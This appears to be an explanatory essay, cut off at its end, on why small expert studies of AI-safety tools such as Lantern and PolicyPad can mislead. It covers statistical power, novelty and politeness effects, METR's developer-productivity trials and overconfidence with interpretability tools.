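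Caine is more pessimistic, calculating that a within-subjects study of 17 people has a power of only 0.49 to detect a large effect. But that figure corresponds to an effect size of 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium. For an effect size of 0.8, the conventional threshold for large, the power is about 0.87. Small within-subjects studies are therefore better at detecting large effects than Caine suggests, though still poor at detecting medium ones.

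Low power also distorts significant results. By the usual convention, a result is significant if there would be less than a 5% chance of one at least as extreme when there is no real difference. With 12 people working under both conditions, the measured effect has to be at least 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in the tool's favour must exaggerate it by at least a quarter. If the true effect is 0.2, the exaggeration is at least threefold. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M (magnitude) error. Ortloff and colleagues also list inflated effects among the dangers of underpowered studies. If journals and companies mostly hear about significant results, they will tend to think new tools are better than they are.

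Group work reduces the amount of evidence further. The 22 people in the PolicyPad study worked in eight groups, and people who have just spent an hour persuading one another don't give independent opinions. A standard formula for the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the average group size, and ρ (rho) measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 22 people in groups averaging 2.75, a ρ of 0.5 gives an effective sample of about 12, and a ρ of 1 gives 8.

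An analysis of the policies should start from a sample size of eight, since each of the eight groups wrote one policy with each tool. Eight groups can still give a clear answer if they all do better with the same tool. If the tools were equally good at prompting novel statements, the chance of that would be under 1%. The chance of at least seven groups doing better with the same tool would be about 7%, which is not statistically significant by the usual 5% threshold.

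Small studies also can't show that two tools are equally good just by finding no significant difference. Suppose 12 people rate two tools and the average difference is exactly zero. The 95% interval still runs from 0.64 standard deviations in favour of one tool to 0.64 in favour of the other. To show that the tools are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Ruling out differences of more than 0.3 standard deviations would take nearly 100 people, even if the tools were identical. The PolicyPad study, with 22 participants, was far too small to do this.

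### Whether the experts are right

All of these intervals for ratings concern only what other experts would say. If researchers asked every auditor in the world whether Lantern helped them find problems, and all of them said yes, there would be no sampling error. The auditors could still be wrong, because none of them knows how many problems they would have found without it.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, can show how much experts' praise should raise confidence in a tool. For example, if 30 of 100 new tools work, and experts praise 80% of those that work and 50% of those that don't (perhaps because they enjoy trying something new), they will praise 24 tools that work and 35 that don't. Praise then raises the chance that a tool works from 30% to 24 in 59, or about 41%.

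Now suppose researchers run a blind test, in which judges rate the work without knowing which tool produced it. If 80% of the 30 working tools and 10% of the 70 useless ones pass, that makes 24 working tools and seven useless ones, so a tool that passes has about a 77% chance of working. The blind test is more informative because useless tools seldom pass it, while working tools pass as often as before.

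With the same invented figures, criticism is stronger evidence than praise. Experts fail to praise six of the working tools and 35 of the useless ones, so a poor reception lowers the chance that a tool works from 30% to about 15%, which is a bigger change in the odds than praise produces.

The 12 experts saw the same demonstration and did the same task, so whatever misled one of them could easily have misled the rest. Adding another expert to the same session would do little to reduce that risk. Applying the calculation separately to each expert would be a mistake, because it would treat their opinions as independent. Twelve favourable opinions would then raise the chance from 30% to more than 99%.

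### Describing behaviour instead of seeking power

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that small uplift studies should give up on statistical tests. Uplift studies measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and five could use only the internet.

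On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Under Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur about half the time even if ChatGPT made no difference. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more people would be statistically significant.

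Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for such studies, because people's ability and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what people do, including their mistakes at each stage. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers in the main study said o1's long answers slowed them down. A company could act on either observation without knowing ChatGPT's average effect on novices.

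This is a good argument for watching people closely when they use safety tools. When an auditor misreads a display, one clear case shows that it can happen and may suggest a remedy. But a company that wants to know whether auditors find more faults with a tool than without it needs a comparison, which a description of their behaviour doesn't provide. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that measuring the size of the uplift would take more participants.

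Descriptive studies still need enough participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on how likely a malicious person is to give up after a failure. If the chance is 1%, the group with AI access should have at least 100 people, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. By the problem-discovery formula, however, 100 people have only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and a 95% chance would take 299. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that the lack of an objectively optimal size doesn't make small studies sufficient.

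McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a more modest remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how AI companies should report tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. McCaslin and colleagues accept that cost may force researchers to use a small sample, and that the results may still be valuable. They ask researchers to state what the study does and doesn't have enough power to show, and to give details of how they recruited participants. They also warn that a company's own employees may be more technically skilled than the people the study is about.

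Researchers who test safety tools could follow the same advice with almost no extra work. For a study in which 12 experts each use two tools, the statement might read: "This study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, but only a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.5. A non-significant difference does not mean the tools are equally good."

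## How much of a favourable rating comes from novelty, politeness and the set-up of the session?

Experts may rate a safety tool highly because it is new, because they want to please the people who built it, or because the session gave it an advantage. These influences can be large, and recruiting more experts doesn't remove them. In studies of computers in schools, the benefit was less than half as big in long studies as in short ones. In an experiment with two identical videos, students who had a preference chose the interviewer's video by about two to one. Nobody has measured the effect of novelty or politeness on the results for Policy Projector or PolicyPad, but we can estimate how strong some of these influences would have to be to explain them.

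### Why new tools do well at first

The novelty effect is a change in behaviour or ratings that happens because a tool is new, and that fades with use. People pay more attention to a new tool, work harder and persist longer, so they get more done and credit the tool. After some weeks the tool becomes routine and their effort returns to its usual level. Their results and ratings then fall, although the tool hasn't changed.

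Suppose an auditor at the bank in the Lantern example normally skims the chatbot's conversations. In the first hour with Lantern, the auditor reads every one carefully because the display is new and interesting, and finds more bad replies. The auditor would have found some of these without Lantern by reading as carefully. Novelty can therefore distort a count of faults as well as an auditor's opinion of the tool.

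Richard Clark, an education researcher, made this argument about computers in schools in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983). Clark drew on a review by James Kulik and colleagues, in which secondary school pupils who learned with computers scored on average 0.32 standard deviations higher in exams than other pupils. The advantage was 0.56 in studies lasting up to four weeks, 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in longer ones. Novelty would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the studies, since the short ones perhaps used exams that matched the lessons more closely.

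Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. Many of these are about gamification, which means adding game features, such as points and badges, to other activities. *Overcoming the novelty effect in online gamified learning systems* describes the typical pattern: activity is high when the system is introduced and drops a few weeks later.

*Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) studied 756 students on introductory programming courses at a Brazilian university. Students in 2016 did their assignments in a plain version of the course software. Students in 2017 and 2018 used a version in which correct answers earned weapons for fighting a monster. The software recorded how often students logged in, how long they worked and how many solutions they submitted. The game's benefit began to shrink after four weeks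 and kept shrinking for two to six more. It then partly recovered, starting between the sixth and tenth weeks, which the researchers call a familiarization effect.

The students were not randomly assigned, so differences between the yearly intakes could have affected the result. The researchers also left out students who failed because of poor attendance (24.2% of the game group and 19.7% of the other group). Some of those students may have lost interest in the game, in which case the true decline was steeper.

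Other studies summarized in the same paper had mixed results. Gamified quizzes improved psychology students' results on the first of three tests but not on the other two. A fitness app's benefit shrank over four weeks but did not disappear. Gamification helped throughout a four-week medical course. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant link between the length of a gamification programme and its effect on behaviour.

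The benefit therefore often fades, but not always, and we can't use these figures to estimate how much of an expert's enthusiasm for a policy-writing tool would last. They are more informative about how quickly it might fade. Where the benefit faded, it took weeks, while the Policy Projector sessions lasted 60 minutes and the PolicyPad sessions 90. Both studies therefore took place entirely within the period when a novelty effect would be strongest.

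### When a good tool starts badly

Unfamiliarity can also lower a rating. Someone who has written policies in documents and spreadsheets for years works quickly in them, but in a new tool has to look for buttons and learn what the labels mean. A tool that would eventually save time may therefore slow people down in the first session. For example, some participants at first confused Policy Projector's concepts with its policies.

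The effects of novelty and unfamiliarity don't necessarily cancel out. An expert can be excited by a tool and slow with it in the same hour, and would then rate it highly but perform poorly. The balance may also vary from person to person. In a six-week study of 19 programming students, which the Brazilian paper also summarizes, gamification at first motivated those with little coding experience and put off those with more, but by the end the pattern had reversed. Nineteen students is a small sample to split into groups, but the result shows how a first impression can mislead in either direction.

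The bank could give Lantern to a random half of its auditors in January and to the rest in March, then have both groups audit the same conversations in March. If the newcomers found more faults, novelty would be the likely reason. If the experienced users found more, they had probably learned to use the tool better. Tracking auditors' results over several months would not alone separate these effects from other changes, because the chatbot and its customers change too. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google used a related method in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) to measure how people's habits of clicking on adverts change over time.

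### A preference between identical videos

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that reveal to participants what result the researchers hope for. The psychologist Martin Orne, who defined the term in 1959, observed that participants often share the researchers' hope that the study will succeed. They try to be helpful and may not realize that this affects their answers.

In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured response bias in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, 200 people, who were either rickshaw drivers or students at an elite scientific institute, watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one of the phones used "my new player", then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. One interviewer was Indian, and the other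 was a foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 |

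Overall, people were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's video as the other one. The ratio was highest, at five to one, when the foreign interviewer spoke to drivers. Dell and colleagues can't tell whether the difference in social status, the presence of a translator, or both caused this.

In a second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 38 of 50 drivers preferred the good one and four preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer claimed the bad one, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. Students were swayed less. One of 50 chose the bad video when nobody claimed it, and ten did when the foreign interviewer claimed it.

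The participants seem to have believed what they said. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player and said it would be great with a little more improvement, even though the two players were identical. Dell and colleagues conclude that even a detailed and convincing opinion can't be taken at face value. The same caution applies to the reasons experts gave for liking Policy Projector's map, though researchers could check some of them, such as the claim that the map shows more cases than a typical slide deck.

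The students are the better comparison for safety experts because they were used to technology and similar in status to the interviewers. Across both interviewers, 49 students preferred the interviewer's video and 25 preferred the other.

In the Policy Projector study, all 12 participants rated finding gaps as easier with the tool than in their normal work. Politeness at the level seen among the students is unlikely to explain this by itself. If the tool were no better and each expert had the students' 66% chance of favouring it, the chance of all 12 doing so would be about 0.7%. With the 83% chance found among drivers who met the foreign interviewer, it would be about 11%. This rough calculation ignores people who would see no difference, and it leaves out novelty, which could also raise ratings.

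We also don't know whether experts are as polite as students. An expert who may have to use a tool at work has a reason to be frank about it. But the Policy Projector participants worked for the same company as its makers, and some may not have wanted to disappoint colleagues.

### What the set-up could have added

Participants in the Policy Projector study always used the tool second, with five extra minutes to search. It isn't known whether this helped, but people often notice more on a second look, when they have also had some practice. The researchers also asked for *additional* gaps, which may have led the four participants who had found none to think there were some to find. These influences could explain anywhere from none to all of the new gaps.

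The PolicyPad study had better controls, because Feng and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the two tools and kept the writing time equal. But several features of the set-up could still have contributed to its main result, which was 40 novel policy statements with PolicyPad and ten with the baseline.

PolicyPad's demonstration was ten minutes longer than the other tool's, and both demonstrations included time to try the features. The extra time may have given groups a head start on ideas, and it probably made it obvious which tool the researchers had invented. But if the number of novel ideas rose in proportion to total time, 40 minutes instead of 30 would produce only a third more of them, and groups produced four times as many with PolicyPad.

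The first author ran every session and followed up on particular points when conversation died down. A follow-up question can prompt a new rule, and someone who helped invent a tool might unintentionally ask better questions when people are using it, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Participants may also have wanted to please the first author. Feng and colleagues noticed that participants rarely challenged one another, and suggest they may have wanted to seem diplomatic. The five who had taken part in the OpenAI workshops may also have felt the tool was partly theirs.

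The simpler tool was a fairly strong baseline, but its users saw only the opening messages of the example conversations, and only if they asked. Some of PolicyPad's advantage may therefore have come from the examples rather than from how the tool displays them. Giving baseline users the same conversations in an ordinary document would have tested this.

For machine-written suggestions to directly account for the whole gap in novel statements, the software would have had to write 30 of the 40, or nearly four per group. That is possible, since participants accepted every suggestion. Suggestions could also have helped indirectly, as one group started slowly and sped up considerably after receiving some. This isn't a bias if the claim is that PolicyPad leads to more novel policies, because the suggestions are part of how it works. But to test whether PolicyPad draws out more of the experts' own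 knowledge, someone would need to count the machine's statements separately.

The judges belonged to the research team, and Feng and colleagues don't mention hiding from them which tool each statement came from. If the true share of novel statements was the same for both tools, the judges must have wrongly accepted about 11 statements from PolicyPad and wrongly rejected about 11 from the baseline. That would be a lot of errors in PolicyPad's favour, particularly since an LLM had already screened out many of the statements.

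No single one of these explanations easily accounts for a fourfold difference, but several together could have made a modest advantage look large.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The problems it lists include novelty, demand characteristics, and an enthusiastic researcher giving people with the AI a fuller introduction. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set of guidelines leads to better studies, but many of the individual remedies have long been used in medicine and psychology, and several take few resources.

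The simplest way to reduce this bias is to stop telling participants who made the tool. In the experiment with the degraded video, when the interviewer claimed neither video, twice as many drivers chose the better one as when the foreign interviewer claimed the worse one. Dell and colleagues also recommend asking for facts instead of opinions, so "Which conversations did you flag, and why?" is a safer question than "Did Lantern help you?"

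An independent facilitator makes a neutral introduction more believable, but the researchers would have to pay and train them, and they may be worse at answering technical questions. Facilitators can also reveal which tool is new by spending longer on it. Giving both tools equal training time helps prevent this, and for PolicyPad it would have added ten minutes to each session. The simpler tool doesn't need a 15-minute demonstration, but groups could use the remaining time to practise. Alternatively, researchers could train people until they can complete a set task with either tool, which is fairer when one is harder to learn.

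Counterbalancing takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't stop people from carrying ideas over from one tool to the next. A group that uses PolicyPad first may remember its example conversations when it moves to the baseline, which would make the tools look more alike than they are. Giving each group only one tool avoids this, but the study then needs many more people.

Participants nearly always know which tool they are using, but their work can be graded by people who don't. The guidelines recommend graders who have no other role in the study and who see the work in random order with identifying details removed. The PolicyPad groups produced about 132 statements. If each statement took five minutes to grade, two outside graders would need 11 hours each. At the participants' rate of $150 for 90 minutes, this would cost about $2,200, compared with the $3,300 that participants received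 in total. Graders might still recognize machine-written statements by their style, so researchers should ask them to guess which tool produced each statement. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

The guidelines also recommend recording effort, which is easy with software that already keeps logs. Suppose auditors find six problems in an hour with Lantern and four in an hour without it, but the logs record 60 minutes of active reading with Lantern and only 40 without. In both conditions, they found one problem for every ten minutes of reading. Lantern may still be useful if it keeps people reading, but the bank would want to know whether that effect lasts.

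A strong baseline takes more work. The guidelines ask researchers to specify and justify what the comparison group uses, which might be no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. For Policy Projector, the baseline could reasonably be a searchable spreadsheet of the same 400 messages, which someone could prepare in an afternoon. The person preparing it should want it to do well. Clark noted that the advantage of new teaching media more or less disappeared when the same teacher prepared both versions of a lesson, which suggests some of the benefit came from better preparation.

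The guidelines recommend using a placeholder interface, with the same layout but without the AI, as a stripped-down version of the tool. A sham version also imitates the feature under test. A sham Lantern would look identical but label conversations suspicious at random. If auditors rated it as highly as the real one, their ratings would be little evidence that Lantern can recognize a suspicious conversation. Building a sham takes time, and using one involves deception, so researchers need ethical approval and must tell participants the truth afterwards. They should also use old or invented conversations, because a sham could distract auditors from customers who are at risk.

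Repeated sessions are the most direct remedy for novelty and unfamiliarity, but they are among the most expensive. A single 90-minute session with 12 experts costs $1,800 in fees at the PolicyPad rate. Weekly sessions for ten weeks, about as long as the Brazilian students took to partly recover, would cost $18,000. Some experts would also drop out, and if those who had lost interest left first, the remaining ratings would be misleadingly high.

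The guidelines' statistical standards are even harder for this field to meet. They call for a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, and for planning around an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no earlier evidence. To meet both standards with 80% power, a study in which everyone uses both tools would need roughly 90 to 150 people. A small team that can't recruit 90 specialists can still use a neutral script, equal training and blinded graders.

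## Can experts tell whether a tool has helped them?

An expert who reports that a tool helped is comparing the session they had with one that never took place. An auditor in the Lantern example can count the bad replies they found with the tool, but can only estimate how many they would have found without it. A self-reported benefit is therefore an estimate, even if the survey question is worded as a request for a plain fact.

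An expert's estimate of how much time a tool saved can be badly wrong even if they remember the session perfectly. Suppose an audit takes 60 minutes with Lantern, and the auditor thinks it would have taken 90 without. They will report that the tool saved a third of their time. If it would in fact have taken 50, the tool added ten minutes. More practice with Lantern won't correct the mistake, because the auditor still doesn't see how long audits take without it.

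Most experts remember working without the tool, and years of that experience might make their estimates of its effect accurate. The best evidence comes from software development, where researchers have compared people's estimates with measured times.

### Sixteen developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were developers on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

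Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After that, a random draw, usually a simulated coin flip, decided whether they could use AI for each task. The order matters because a developer who already knew they could use AI might have picked different tasks. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

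Becker and colleagues also described the trial to outside experts and offered them more money for more accurate forecasts.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
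| Measured result | 19% more |

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The measured result was a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so even at the low end their estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable. At the central figure, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would think the same job would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

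The developers could often tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged how much difference AI would make. The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task and usually recorded their screens as well. Reporting those times is much easier than judging AI's effect, because it involves only time they actually spent.

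The recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before giving up and doing the work by hand.

Working with AI may have felt faster because it felt easier. One developer said it "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, but that doesn't show that it saved them time, since they may have had other good reasons, such as ease. Their mistaken belief that AI sped them up may have caused some of the slowdown, because they were free to stop using it if they noticed it was slowing them down.

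This trial is poor evidence about current AI tools. The models are long out of date, and the developers knew their enormous projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues note that in an earlier trial, programmers finished a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The finding about self-report is less dated because it concerns the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. But it comes from 16 people in one occupation, so researchers can't correct other surveys by subtracting the same 39-point error.

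*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found a narrower problem, as developers' ratings of their own performance and effort tracked their measured performance about as well with AI as without it. The two results are compatible because someone can know that a task went well without knowing how it would have gone with other tools.

Reviews of the wider literature also find that results depend on who reports them. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, users or vendors reported the largest gains and independent researchers measured the smallest, a difference of roughly 70 percentage points between the extremes. Some of that spread must come from differences in tools and tasks, since the studies cover three generations of models.

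Survey wording can also hide harm. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) points out that a positively worded statement may record a bad outcome only as disagreement. If an auditor disagrees that "Lantern helped me find problems", the bank can't tell whether Lantern made no difference or made them harder to find.

### When people refuse to work without the tool

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that can carry out whole programming tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks.

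The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable because many of the most relevant tasks never entered the trial.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some people declined to take part at all.

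Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of the first five and six hours on each of the other five, for an average saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers randomize. Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that people are willing to submit.

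Refusals after the random draw are worse because they bias even that comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest no-AI tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

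Time became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and it wasn't obvious how many of those minutes to count toward the task. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its raw figures are too low, but it doesn't claim to know by how much.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) made a rough estimate that AI saved developers 6% of their time across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped those the most, the estimate rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and warns that no calculation can truly correct for missing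 data.

The difference between 12% and 5% also suggests that developers had some idea where AI would help. This evidence is weak because TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly to bring out a larger difference. But experts may be able to tell which uses of a tool help most, even if they overestimate how much it helps in all of them.

A trial of an auditing tool could have the same problem. If a company's auditors rely on Petri every day, few may agree to do half their audits without it, and those who agree may benefit least from it. Researchers would then need a control condition that auditors will accept. METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task.

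METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An AI company could compare two versions of an auditing tool this way. It would learn what the new version adds to the old one, but not whether either is better than no tool.

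### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

Surveys avoid the problem of an unpopular control condition because nobody has to give up a tool. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces because of AI.

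The answers can differ because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes.

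The original workload of four documents and four code changes used to take eight hours and now takes six, so by that measure the engineer is 33% more productive. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a 50% gain. If the engineer divides their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. For example, if value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

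The gap can be much larger when AI makes a task almost effortless. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Suppose Lantern can draw a chart in a minute that would take an auditor a day by hand. An auditor who makes ten charts can truthfully say that Lantern saved two working weeks, even if nobody reads the charts and the audit is no better. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern in software, where developers with AI write much more code but don't release proportionally more new software.

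In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 3x, meaning that the work would have taken three times as long without AI. The median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. Returning developers in the second trial saved 18% of their time, which is a speed of about 1.2x. The survey covered different people and later tools, and the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so the difference doesn't measure exaggeration.

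METR gives several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people had no settled figure in mind. METR also examined seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

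METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the first trial. They may also have adjusted too far, or they may do work in which AI helps less. If knowing about one experiment can change people's estimates, those estimates depend partly on what people expect a reasonable figure to be. A safety team that has just heard a tool's inventors describe its benefits could raise its estimates.

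METR still defends surveys as cheap, broad and easy to run inside AI companies. They can also cover questions that would be very hard to study by experiment. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed and surveying enough people (Anthropic has published staff surveys with fewer than 20 respondents). It also recommends giving priority to managers or productivity researchers over the people who use the tools. Managers may see more of the results and be less attached to the tool, but they haven't seen how the same work would have gone without it either.

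These surveys may soon matter directly for safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies ask staff how much AI speeds up their different tasks, and suggests that a speed-up in oversight could mean a greater capacity to oversee models. But that depends on how useful the faster work is. An employee who reads twice as many transcripts in a day has not doubled the company's oversight if the extra transcripts are trivial, or if the employee now misses more in each one.

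Surveys are more useful when combined with other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined employee surveys with internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of that work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

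### Confidence in a tool that people misread

Programmers at least find out whether their code runs, but people who use a tool to understand a model may get no such signal. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people using two such tools, which show the facts about a case that most influence a model's prediction. The models were much simpler than LLMs and predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

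Kaur and colleagues recruited 11 data scientists at a large technology company and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, so the model learned that being 38 predicts a high income. Participants got credit for a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even so, they identified only 2.5 of the six on average. Four noticed the age problem, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under several names.

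The participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted a tool because it was popular or publicly available.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do so.

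Nobody in either study looked for the problems without a tool, so the tools may still have helped. Finding 2.5 problems with a tool could be an improvement on finding one without it. The result shows that people's confidence in reading a tool is a poor guide to how much they have learned from it. According to Kaur et al. (2024), several other studies have also found that people misuse and over-trust interpretability tools.

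Newer tools may change the problem without removing it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce plain-text descriptions, so an auditor doesn't have to decode a chart, but the auditor may find a false description harder to doubt than a confusing chart.

### When a safety expert's impression deserves trust

None of this means that expert judgement is worthless. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to establish when it deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

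1. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what is happening or what will happen next.
2. The expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those clues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though they couldn't at first explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public clue to a share's future value would already have affected its price.

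Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy, or "fractionated". A financial auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Experts can't tell from their confidence where their skill ends, because people tend to feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of each judgement. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value.

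By these standards, the experts in a safety study are more trustworthy on some questions than others. They can reliably say whether a button confused them. A PolicyPad user who changes a rule and regenerates the chatbot's reply sees within seconds how the change affected that reply, so with practice they could become good at predicting such effects. A therapist may recognize an alarming message from long experience with patients, but gets little feedback on how thousands of strangers will react to a chatbot's answer.

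Asking experts whether a tool helped them is a poor way to find out, because auditors may never learn about the faults they missed. If Lantern shows nothing suspicious and the auditor moves on, the session feels like a success even if the chatbot had a fault that Lantern failed to reveal.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call environments where this happens "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check hunches about who would develop typhoid. The physician didn't wash their hands between patients, so they spread the disease and the hunches came true. Safety work could produce a milder version of this problem. Suppose the bank blocks every customer whose conversation Lantern flags, and none of them goes on to misuse the chatbot. The auditors may conclude that Lantern prevented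 a lot of harm, but blocked customers couldn't have misused the chatbot even if Lantern had chosen them at random.

The bank could give its auditors better feedback by choosing at random which weeks they work with Lantern. Someone who doesn't know which weeks those were would confirm the faults they find. The auditors would estimate Lantern's effect before seeing the counts of confirmed faults. After a few months, the bank could show them how their estimates compared with the measured difference, so that they could learn from their errors. Some would probably object to the weeks without Lantern, as METR's developers objected to working without AI, so the bank should start before they come to depend on it.

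## What happened when a lab rested a safety judgement on a survey of its staff?

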